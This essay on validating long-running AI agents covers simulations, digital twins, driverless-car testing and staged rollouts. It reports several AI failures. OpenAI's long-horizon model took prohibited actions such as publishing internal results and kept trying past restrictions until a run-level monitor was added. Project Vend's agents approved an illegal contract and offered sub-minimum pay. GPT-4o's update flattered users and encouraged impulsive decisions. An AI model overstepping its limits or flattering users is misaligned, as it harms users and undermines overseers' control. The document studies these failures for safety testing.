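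Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times that number. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A simulated customer that runs on the same model as the agent may likewise be too eager to please to haggle the way a real customer would.

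The agents still failed in other ways. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone who reported thefts a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's organizers had to step in. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training models to be helpful, which can make them too eager to please. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of a similar eagerness to please.

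The customers' behavior changed too. Anthropic says it helped that its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. It later noticed that they were playing fewer tricks on Claudius in general, so it gave Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom and found creative ways to get goods for free. A machine that has stopped losing money with bored customers may therefore start losing it again with new ones.

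### What the simulation could have contained

| What went wrong in the real shops | How a simulated business deals with it |
|---|---|
| Claudius set prices too low and promised delivery too soon | The simulated year shows it, because bad prices reduce the final balance, and Vending-Bench 2 includes late deliveries and customers who demand refunds |
| Claudius and Seymour Cash talked all night | A simulation could have shown it, since it takes only the two agents and enough simulated time |
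| Both agents accepted an illegal contract, and Claudius offered illegally low pay | A simulation could have shown it if a tester had written such a request and checked the answer against the law |
| An employee invented votes, and Claudius announced the wrong chief executive | The failure came from a person nobody had modelled |
| Employees kept pressing for discounts, shared the joke and eventually lost interest | The failure, and part of the recovery, came from a group of people nobody had modelled |

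This sorting relies on hindsight. A tester can easily write an onion contract into a simulation now that the real one is known, but nobody had a particular reason to before the employee proposed it. The same is true of the invented votes. The changing mood of the office is harder to add, because it depended on people watching one another's tricks and eventually finding an AI shopkeeper normal. To simulate that, a tester would have to know how quickly people tire of the tricks.

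Vending-Bench 2 builds on experience from real deployments, so some of its difficulties may be there because they had already happened in those deployments. The first row of the table therefore doesn't show that the benchmark predicted anything either.

The comparison between the simulated and real businesses is also poorly controlled. The model, tools, instructions and number of machines all changed between the two phases of Project Vend, and Anthropic says there was no clean line between the phases, so the results don't show how much of the recovery came from the better model. Most of the customers worked for Anthropic, which made the model, and knew more than most people about how to confuse it. There are also few real sites. Apart from Anthropic's offices and the newsroom, Andon Labs has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. Even if all these businesses failed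 in ways the simulation had missed, there would be too few of them to estimate how often that happens.

Every failure in a real shop can improve the next simulation, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of test. Vending-Bench 2 added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands to the original version, and every later model has to cope with them before anyone trusts it with a real business. A developer who adds the onion contract and the invented votes to a simulation can test each new model against them overnight, instead of waiting for another employee to think of them.

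But the improvement comes only after somebody has suffered the failure. It also works better for single tricks than for general behavior. A dishonest supplier can follow a script, but simulated customers stayed easygoing across dozens of models and several attempts to correct this. Training on real behavior has had mixed results. In Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' comparison, MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users, had the lowest overall score of the six. Park and colleagues raised a model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on other participants' interviews and answers to the same survey questions. The model still did not play the economic games like a person. It became too generous instead of too selfish, and predicted the same choices for almost everyone.

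### Months with the same people

The largest gap in the evidence is about how people behave over long periods. The tests on τ-Bench cover single conversations, and Park and colleagues' participants returned only once, after two weeks. The failures that make a month-long test worthwhile take longer to develop. After ten correct orders, the clerk may stop checking and miss a mistake she would have caught in the first week. Someone who wants free goods may try several stories, as Anthropic's employees did, and keep using the one that works.

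*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) already simulates people over 60 days, as characters who pursue goals, receive messages and live with the consequences of earlier actions. In early trials, the characters chose actions that turned out well even when the instructions asked for setbacks, and they finished long projects unrealistically fast. Gong and colleagues now have the model write several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and pick one at random. But their scores measure whether a character's life is coherent, which they say is not the same as fidelity to real individuals. They list other projects that compare simulated behavior with long records of real people's activities, but such records show what people do from day to day, not how their trust in a particular agent grows or breaks down.

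A direct check would follow perhaps 50 supplier clerks who deal with the same purchasing agent for six months. Researchers would build a simulated version of each clerk from her first month of emails, then have the agent deal with it for five simulated months. They could then compare how many real and simulated clerks stopped checking orders, how many raised their opening price, and when each change began. The study would take six months however fast the models were, and its results might not apply to a later agent that bargains harder.

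## Can digital twins stand in for markets, machines and institutions?

Nobody can check a simulation of a clerk's sixth month of dealings until the real clerk has worked that month. The foundry that casts the purchasing agent's pump housings presents a similar problem, although metal is more predictable than people. A housing takes days to cast and machine, the furnace wears, and other customers' orders lengthen the queue. A tester who can't wait that long might connect the agent to a digital twin, a computer model of a specific real system, updated with measurements from that system.

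### What makes a model a twin

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) gives a stricter definition. A twin imitates a natural, engineered or social system, receives new data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways between the twin and the system. The foundry's twin would take in furnace temperatures and new orders every hour and predict when each casting will be ready, and the manager would use the predictions to decide what to cast next. According to the report's chapter *The Digital Twin Landscape*, the term emerged at NASA around 2010, and much of the early work was on maintaining airframes and aircraft engines.

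The chapter describes three kinds of check that a twin needs:

- Verification is the check that the program solves its own equations correctly. If the foundry's twin contains a formula for how fast iron cools, verification shows whether the code computes that formula without mistakes.
- Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Here, engineers would compare the predicted cooling times with those of real castings.
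- Uncertainty quantification puts a size on the possible errors and traces them to their sources. The twin should predict delivery on day 24, give or take three days, and not just on day 24.

A model can pass verification and fail validation, because a program can solve the wrong equations correctly. Validation is also specific to the model's intended use, so a twin that predicts the foundry's gas bill to within 1% may be useless for predicting when a pump housing will arrive.

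Experts repeatedly told the National Academies' committee that the publicity around digital twins outweighs the evidence of their success. Even in aviation, where the idea started, the US Air Force's program for twins of individual airframes still had significant gaps to close before the military could adopt it. The committee also found that methods for assessing fidelity are mature for some models based on a single branch of physics, but less mature for models fitted to data and for models that combine several kinds of system. A twin of a market, or of a foundry with a furnace, a workforce and a queue of customers, would need these less mature methods.

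### Checking a 90-day prediction

A twin might simulate 90 days at the foundry in a minute, but its 90-day predictions can only be checked against 90 days of real outcomes. The tester can either wait for the next 90 days to pass or set the twin to the foundry's state on a past date, have it simulate the next 90 days without further data, and compare the result with what happened. Ten years of records contain 40 separate quarters to test this way.

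Data from past quarters can test the twin only if the foundry still works as it did then. If it replaced its furnace two years ago, only the last eight quarters are useful. A twin that predicted all eight correctly could still be wrong in up to 31% of quarters, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The National Academies conclude that validation has to continue for as long as the twin is in use, because the real system, its sensors and the decisions the twin supports all change.

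Shorter predictions are much easier to check. In two years, engineers can compare about 730 next-day predictions with the results. But a twin with a good record on next-day predictions can still have an error that matters over a quarter. Suppose it underestimates the furnace's stoppages by 15 minutes a day. Each morning's measurements correct the previous day's error, so nobody notices it. In a 90-day prediction, which gets no such corrections, the error grows to 22.5 hours, almost a full day of production.

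Once the simulated clock in an accelerated test passes today's date, there are no real measurements yet to update the digital twin, so it becomes an ordinary simulation that started from accurate data.

### Records of other people's decisions

Old outcomes are also of little use if the agent will make different decisions from the people on record. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, state this condition precisely. They call a twin "interventionally correct" if, for practically every starting state x₀ and every sequence of actions a₁ to a_T,

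distribution of X̂(x₀, a₁…a_T) = distribution of X(a₁…a_T) given x₀

X̂ is the series of outcomes the twin produces, and X is the series that would occur in reality if somebody took the same actions. The twin has to produce late deliveries, for instance, as often as the real foundry would under the same orders, but it does not have to predict each outcome.

Records do not include the outcomes of actions nobody took. Cornish and colleagues show that we therefore cannot use records to certify a digital twin as correct without strong assumptions, most importantly that nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and its outcome.

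Suppose the foundry cooled 80% of its castings quickly, and 5% of those cracked. The foreman cooled the other 20% slowly because they had awkward shapes and he expected them to crack if cooled quickly, but he never wrote down his reasons. The tester wants to know how many castings would crack if an agent cooled all of them quickly to save time. If half of the awkward ones would crack, the answer is 14% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%). A twin that predicts 5% would match the records perfectly, but the true rate would be almost three times as high.

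Cornish and colleagues propose looking for cases in which a twin must be wrong, whatever the foreman's reasons were. In the example, 4% of all castings were cooled quickly and cracked. Another 20% were cooled slowly, and any number of those might have cracked if cooled quickly. If every casting were cooled quickly, then, between 4% and 24% would crack. Leaving sampling error aside, a twin that predicts 30% must be wrong, while one that predicts 10% may be right or wrong. The reasoning comes from a result by the econometrician Charles Manski, which Cornish and colleagues extend to sequences of actions.

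This kind of check gets weaker as runs get longer. If the agent would make the same choice as the people on record 90% of the time, only about 4% of recorded runs will match its choices over 30 decisions (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). A simple calculation of the same kind then gives a range about 96 percentage points wide, which almost any prediction fits inside. Cornish and colleagues' bounds can be considerably more informative than Manski's, but they too can only show that a twin is inaccurate, not that it is accurate.

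The foundry could avoid this problem with an experiment that chooses at random which castings to cool quickly, so the foreman's judgement would not affect the choice. Some castings would crack, and each one would still take its normal time to cool.

### Why driving is the best case

The difficulty of testing for rare failures arose with driverless cars long before it did with AI agents. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra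 and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide this evidence and that developers would need other methods.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method. Most driving is uneventful, so the test makes dangerous moments more common and then corrects the results for their added frequency.

1. The researchers build a simulation of ordinary traffic from recorded driving, so they know how likely each maneuver is in each situation.
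2. They train the simulated cars around the test car to make a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in sharply, at carefully chosen moments. The rest of the time these cars drive normally.
3. They count the test car's crashes, but give each one a weight that reflects how much more often the test produced those events than ordinary traffic would.

The estimated crash rate is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ C_i × P(x_i)/q(x_i)

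where n is the number of runs, C_i is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not, P(x_i) is the probability of the run's events in ordinary traffic, and q(x_i) is their probability in the test. If a certain cut-in happens once in 100,000 runs in ordinary traffic and once in 100 in the test, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

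On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about one run in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates. The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test by Feng and colleagues | Runs in ordinary simulated traffic | Runs with hostile traffic | Speed-up |
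|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

Much like the chip maker's oven, this test applies a stress and uses a formula to convert the result back to normal conditions. Here the stress is on the car's surroundings, and the conversion factor comes from the known probabilities of each event. If those probabilities are right, the factor is better founded than one based on a guessed activation energy. But the speed-ups were measured against simulated traffic, so they are not evidence that this traffic behaves like real traffic. The method also covers only other vehicles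 and the shape of the road, leaving weather for later work.

A tester of the purchasing agent could apply this idea by making suppliers deliver late or send wrong parts more often than usual. To convert the results into a monthly failure rate, the tester would need to know how often suppliers actually do this, and how often one mistake follows another. Long runs make the conversion harder because the weight P(x)/q(x) is a product over all the steps of a run. The more events the test changes, the more the weights can vary, and a few runs may then determine the whole estimate.

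Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, relies heavily on simulation. Replaying recorded traffic is not enough, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so the company uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the test car. An automated critic looks for bad driving in the millions of miles that Waymo's cars travel each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

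Waymo (2026) also introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates what the car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would pick up in a given scene. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can produce scenes the fleet has never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can also use a recorded drive to simulate what might have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way. Realistic images are not evidence that simulated objects move as real ones would, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

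Waymo acknowledges that even here, longer scenes are harder to simulate because their quality is harder to keep stable. It has built a more efficient version of the model for longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating who goes first in a narrow lane.

Simulation suits driving because most encounters are over in seconds and obey well-known physics. A car's braking distance depends on its speed, its tires and the road surface. Other drivers are less predictable, but they usually brake, swerve or carry on, and most of them never meet the same car again. Simulations of driving can also be checked against a great deal of data. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars now add 50 million miles every quarter. At 25 miles per hour, that is two million hours of driving, or 720 million stretches of ten seconds. Each quarter therefore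 provides hundreds of millions of outcomes for checking ten-second predictions, but only one for checking a prediction about the whole quarter.

At that pace the fleet also covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about a year and a half. But it drives those miles after release, with passengers on board. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the roads.

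### Batteries, cells and real hardware

Physical processes that develop over months are harder to simulate reliably, even when the physics is familiar. Suppose another agent manages charging for a warehouse's electric forklifts. It fully charges every battery each evening because that is convenient, but lithium-ion batteries generally age faster when they sit fully charged. This policy may look excellent for a month but ruin the batteries in three years.

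A twin of the batteries can run through those three years quickly. Suppose the real batteries lose 1% of their capacity in the first month. If the loss is proportional to time, they will have lost 36% after 36 months. If it grows with the square root of time, as it does in some simple models of ageing, they will have lost only 6%. Both formulas match the first month's total, and their predictions during that month never differ by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A workshop's measurements may well be too rough to show this difference, so a month of data could support either a twin that predicts the batteries will still be healthy after three years or one that predicts they will be worn out.

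Engineers can use older batteries of the same type to decide between the formulas, if somebody charged them in a similar way. They can also heat new batteries to age them faster, though the heat may start a reaction that would not occur in the warehouse. Heating hardly works for living cells. A culture of human cells might double about once a day at 37 °C, and a few degrees more will harm the cells rather than speed their growth. An agent that runs a two-week culture can practice on a simulated one in seconds, but somebody still has to grow real cells for two weeks to check the simulation.

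Engineers can also make a test more realistic by connecting a real device to a simulation of everything around it, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. For example, a forklift's real charging controller might receive voltage and temperature readings from a simulated battery. The simulation has to run at normal speed because the controller measures time by its own clock. If the simulation ran an hour of charging in a minute, the temperature readings would rise 60 times too fast, and the controller might shut the charger down.

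Feng and colleagues similarly tested a real Lincoln among simulated cars on their test tracks. The Lincoln took as long to brake as it would on a public road, so all the time saved came from needing 156 runs instead of 25 million.

Engineers who have the controller's software can run it on an ordinary computer with a simulated clock, so an hour of charging may take a second. This test misses faults that depend on the electronics, such as a sensor that drifts as it warms up. If they instead connect a real battery to a simulated warehouse, the battery really ages, but three years of ageing take three years, minus any idle time they can safely skip.

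### A market that reacts to the order

A replay of past prices leaves out the effect of the agent's own orders. Someone buying many shares has to persuade more and more owners to sell, and pays more for the last share than for the first.

Traders often estimate the effect with a square-root rule:

price change ≈ volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Volatility here is the standard deviation of the price's daily movement, and daily volume is the total amount traders buy in a day. If a share has a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the daily volume raises the price by about 0.2% (2% × √0.01). An order ten times as large, for 10% of the daily volume, raises it by about 0.6%, only about three times as much.

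If the price rises along this curve as the agent buys, the agent pays on average two-thirds of the final increase. It loses a similar amount when it sells, assuming that the effect of its purchase has faded by then. Take a strategy that, according to the replay, earns 0.3% on every trade:

| Order as a share of daily volume | Price change by the end of the order | Cost of buying and selling again | Real result of the trade |
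|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.27% gain |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.03% gain |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.84% | 0.54% loss |

The replay shows a gain of 0.3% in every row. A tester who starts with small orders would find that the replay matches reality, and might then trust it for large orders.

Adding the rule to the replay is an easy improvement, but the rule describes an average over many orders. A particular order may move the price much more, for instance on a day when bad news has scared buyers away. The rule also doesn't cover traders who learn to recognize the agent. If the agent buys at 10:00 every Monday, others may start buying at 9:55.

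Fitting a better model to past trades raises the same problem as the foreman's decisions, because the reasons for the trades weren't recorded. People tend to buy when they expect the price to rise, so the rise after a large purchase comes partly from the purchase and partly from the news that prompted it. A twin that attributes the whole rise to the purchase will overestimate how much an agent's purchase raises the price when the agent buys for some other reason, such as a monthly savings plan.

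The pump manufacturer buys too little steel to move the price on its own. But if 5,000 companies used the same purchasing agent, and each copy ordered 0.002% of the daily volume in response to the same news on the same morning, their orders would make up 10% of the volume. That would move a price with 2% volatility by about 0.6%, compared with less than 0.01% for a single order. A test of a single copy cannot show this combined effect, however realistic its market is.

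In a live-trading test, the agent trades with real money. Unlike in a backtest, which uses past prices, the agent's orders reach the market and the model cannot have memorized the prices, because they do not exist yet. However, a $10,000 account is usually too small to show how the agent's orders would affect the price if it managed millions. The test also runs at normal speed and needs a long time to distinguish skill from luck.

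Suppose a trading agent's expected profit over a year equals one standard deviation of its yearly results. Over three months, its expected profit is a quarter as large but the standard deviation is half as large, so the ratio of expected profit to standard deviation is 0.5. In that time, an agent with no skill and equally variable results has a 31% chance of earning at least the first agent's expected profit. The ratio grows with the square root of time, so it takes four years to reach 2, roughly the level at which statisticians stop attributing results to chance. Running a hundred copies at once adds little, because they all trade through the same events. A developer who releases a new model every few months will never have four years of results for any one model.

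### Courts, banks and regulators

The National Academies' definition of a digital twin includes social systems, so in principle a bank or a court could have one. Software can apply an institution's timetables and fees, but decisions that depend on somebody's judgement are much harder to model.

One reason is that there are few cases to learn from. Suppose a court has ruled on 12 disputes over cancelled orders for custom-made parts, and a model predicts 10 of the rulings correctly. Its true accuracy could be anywhere between about 52% and 98%. If the supplier won nine of the cases, a model that always predicts a win for the supplier would get nine right, so there is little evidence that the more complicated model is better. If parliament changes the law on cancellations, the 12 cases may no longer be relevant. A bank has many more decisions on record, but few of them may concern overdrafts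 for small manufacturers under this year's lending policy.

The cases on record are also not a random sample. Many disputes settle before a judge rules, and those that reach a ruling tend to be ones both sides thought they could win. Companies rarely ask for an overdraft they expect the bank to refuse. An agent that sues over every late box or applies for credit each week would bring cases of a kind the institution has seldom seen. Cornish and colleagues describe this obstacle for records in general, but it is worse here because the tester can't run an experiment. Judges won't decide cases at random to help validate a model, whereas a foundry can randomly vary how it cools castings.

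Officials also have discretion. Two loan officers at the same bank may reach different decisions on the same accounts, and either may decide differently after a bad quarter. A good model would reproduce this variation, but records normally contain only one decision per application, so they do not show how another officer would have decided. Institutions can also change their rules in response to agents. If thousands of agents start filing objections with a regulator because filing is free, the regulator may introduce a fee, making its earlier responses a poor guide to later ones.

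A tester can still learn how the agent handles each possible decision without predicting which one the bank will make. The purchasing agent's request for an overdraft can lead to an approval, a refusal, a demand for more documents or no reply. The tester can run the agent many times with each of these outcomes and record how often it then makes a serious mistake. Like a test that starts late in the month, this does not show how often each situation arises.

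A rough limit on the missing figure is sometimes enough. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in at most 3% of runs whatever the bank replies, but in 40% of runs if the bank stays silent for ten days, because the agent then applies to three other lenders at once. Without information about the bank, the failure rate could be as high as 40%. If the company's files show that the bank answered all of its last 60 requests within ten days, silence probably follows fewer than 5% of requests, which would put the overall failure rate below 5% (0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.85%). However, the company's finance director wrote those 60 requests, and the bank may take longer to answer if software starts sending it one every week.

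## What can a staged rollout show, and how soon?

In a staged rollout, the developer releases the agent to a small group first, and to larger groups only if no serious problem appears. The purchasing agent then deals with the real bank, suppliers and market, so nobody has to check how well a stand-in matches them. This is the surest way to find out, for example, how a bank treats weekly overdraft requests from software. But each stage runs at normal speed, and the agent's mistakes cost real people money.

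### From shadow running to full release

In shadow running, the agent receives the same emails and prices as the company's human buyer and records what it would do, but the software sends none of the agent's messages. This shows whether the agent can handle real emails, outages and changed interfaces. But as in a replay, the supplier replies to the buyer, not the agent, so shadow running tests single decisions better than a month of dealings.

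Limited internal use usually comes next. The developer has the agent buy supplies for the developer's own company, perhaps with a spending limit and an employee who reads each order before it goes out. After that, a small share of customers, say 1%, gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, so that the developer can compare the two groups over the same weeks in what software companies call an A/B test. If the new version does well, the developer raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%.

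The first group to receive a model may not be typical of later ones. OpenAI (2026) offered its model GPT-6.1 Sol first to subscribers on the Pro plan, then to those on the Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. Pro subscribers may well use a model differently from schools. A random 1% of all customers would be a better sample.

Before a stage begins, the developer should fix the criteria for stopping it, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. For the purchasing agent, one order above the spending limit might end the stage at once, while late deliveries would end it only if they were clearly more common than with the old version. The second criterion needs a lot of data. Suppose late deliveries occur in 1% of months with the old version and 2% with the new one. The developer needs about 2,300 months of use in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference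 at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 companies in each group, that takes about 23 months.

It is also harder to stop a rollout of an agent than one of a program that keeps nothing between uses. When the developer rolls back to the old version, that version takes over the new version's notes, open orders and contracts, including any mistakes in them. The developer can save the agent's state before each stage and restore it later, but this does not cancel orders already placed with suppliers.

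### How large the next stage can be

Suppose 1,000 runs of the agent have finished without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, so a next stage of 10,000 runs could have 30 failures. Starting with more runs doesn't lower that number if the next stage grows in proportion. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.03%, and a stage of 100,000 runs could again have 30 failures.

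A developer can also choose the size of the next stage based on the loss it is prepared to risk. If each failure costs somebody £5,000 and the developer will accept an expected loss of £15,000, then after 1,000 clean runs the next stage can have at most 1,000 runs (0.003 × 1,000 × £5,000 = £15,000). That would double the agent's total use instead of multiplying it by eleven.

The rule of three does not use what the developer knew before the first run. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, include that knowledge through a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior probability and updates it as evidence arrives. In the simplest version, the developer states only the prior probability P that the system is free of the fault in question and will never fail because of it. The reasoning then has three steps.

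1. A fault-free system passes every run, past and future.
2. A faulty one has some chance x of getting through all the runs so far without a failure. If the next stage is m times as large as all past runs together, its chance of getting through both is x to the power m + 1.
3. Nobody knows x, so the method takes the value that makes the future look worst.

The chance that the next stage brings no failure is then at least

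min over x of [P + (1 − P) × x^(m+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

With P = 0.9 and m = 5, the worst value of x is about 0.69 and the result is 0.94. The worst fault has a middling frequency, because a frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a very rare one would probably not appear in the next stage either.

| Size of the next stage compared with all past runs | Failures the rule of three still allows | Chance of no failure if P is 50% | Chance of no failure if P is 90% |
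|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.6 | at least 95% | at least 99% |
| Equal | 3 | at least 83% | at least 97% |
| 10 times | 30 | at least 60% | at least 93% |
| 100 times | 300 | at least 52% | at least 91% |

A clean record gives the developer much more confidence in a small increase in use, but almost no more confidence in a hundredfold increase than it had before the first run. Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future use that the record supports the "confidence horizon". A clean stage lengthens the horizon and so allows more use, which lengthens it again if nothing goes wrong. They call this process bootstrapping.

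The horizon gets shorter in calendar time as the number of users grows. With a prior of 92% and a required confidence of 95%, a safe record supports five times as much further use as it contains. A fixed fleet of driverless vehicles that has run safely for two months can therefore run for another ten. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, one safe year supports only about a year and a half more. Software can spread much faster. Two safe weeks with 1% of users support another ten weeks at that level, but only about 17 hours with all users.

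Aviation already works in a similar way, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Test pilots might make 1,000 flights before an aircraft type enters service, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million. At the start, people need to be confident only about the first six months of a small fleet, not about all those millions of flights. That fleet's record then supports confidence in the next six months of a larger one.

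### What bootstrapping assumes

The method assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of failure each time, so it works only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. Similarly, a purchasing agent's clean record from a quiet spring is weak evidence of how it will perform in December, when its customers all order at once. A single serious failure also invalidates the argument, and the developer has to start again with a different one.

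The prior is a bigger obstacle. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of perfection is plausible for a simple safety device, such as one that brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close, but generally not for complex systems that rely on machine learning. For those, they suggest a weaker prior, that the failure rate is probably below some very small figure. The weaker prior works only over short periods. If the figure is one failure in 100,000 months, an agent that fails at exactly that rate still has a 99% chance of getting through the next 1,000 months, so the calculation is nearly the same as for a perfect agent. Over 100,000 months, its chance falls to 37%.

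Updates also make it harder to rely on earlier results, since every new version is strictly a new system. Bishop and colleagues would still count the old record if there were convincing evidence that the change had not made the system less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a driverless car's old record adds to confidence when the car moves to somewhat easier conditions. In its example, 200 clean driving scenarios in the new conditions gave a confidence of 84.4% on their own. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raised this to 89.9%, and the gain had begun to level off. Evidence that a new version is no less safe is hard to get for a language model, because a model that is better on average may still have a fault that the old one lacked.

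### Internal use of a long-running model

A staged rollout can reveal a lot before any customer is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI had allowed a limited number of monitored uses. While pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes took actions that its instructions or the company's restrictions prohibited, including publishing results it should have kept inside the company.

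OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behavior. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. The company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of checking each action separately, and can pause the run and alert the user.

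Before restoring limited access, OpenAI retested the model with the new safeguards in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

The staged approach worked here in that OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. It is less certain how well the repair worked. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, users or incidents, so an outsider can't calculate what failure rate the weeks without observed failures rule out. The replayed situations covered failures the company already knew about, and it acknowledges that the model did not necessarily try the same thing again each time. If a model had a different unusual behavior, OpenAI might discover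 it only after more incidents.

### An update that users liked

A small trial can also give misleading results. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The update was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before releasing a model update. Its offline evaluations, which put prepared questions to the model, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released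 the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much users liked the update, but it would not have solved the problem, because people sometimes like a model for agreeing with them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it suspects made the model more agreeable. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback that may have caused the fault. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts.

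OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can rate a flattering answer within seconds, but may take weeks to notice that the model has encouraged a bad decision.

Once everybody had the update, OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the behavior was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and that it may add a trial phase in which volunteers give direct feedback.

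### Eight hundred cars asking for help

Some failures appear only when many copies run at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars held up traffic. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

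Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to fetch it.

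A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose 20 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each of 800 cars asks for help once every two hours, or about 7 requests a minute in total. In a blackout, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. If all 800 were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can handle. The queue grows until about 400 cars are standing still, each for about ten minutes. A fleet of 100 cars with the same 20 assistants would send at most 10 requests a minute and would hardly have to wait.

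A company that kept only a few assistants for its first 100 cars might see the jam early, but only if a blackout happened during that stage. Millions of miles in normal conditions help little, because 829 cars in one blackout are closer to one trial than to 829 independent ones. The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. If 5,000 copies each refer unusual invoices to a human, and a large supplier changes its invoice format overnight, they will all do so on the same morning.

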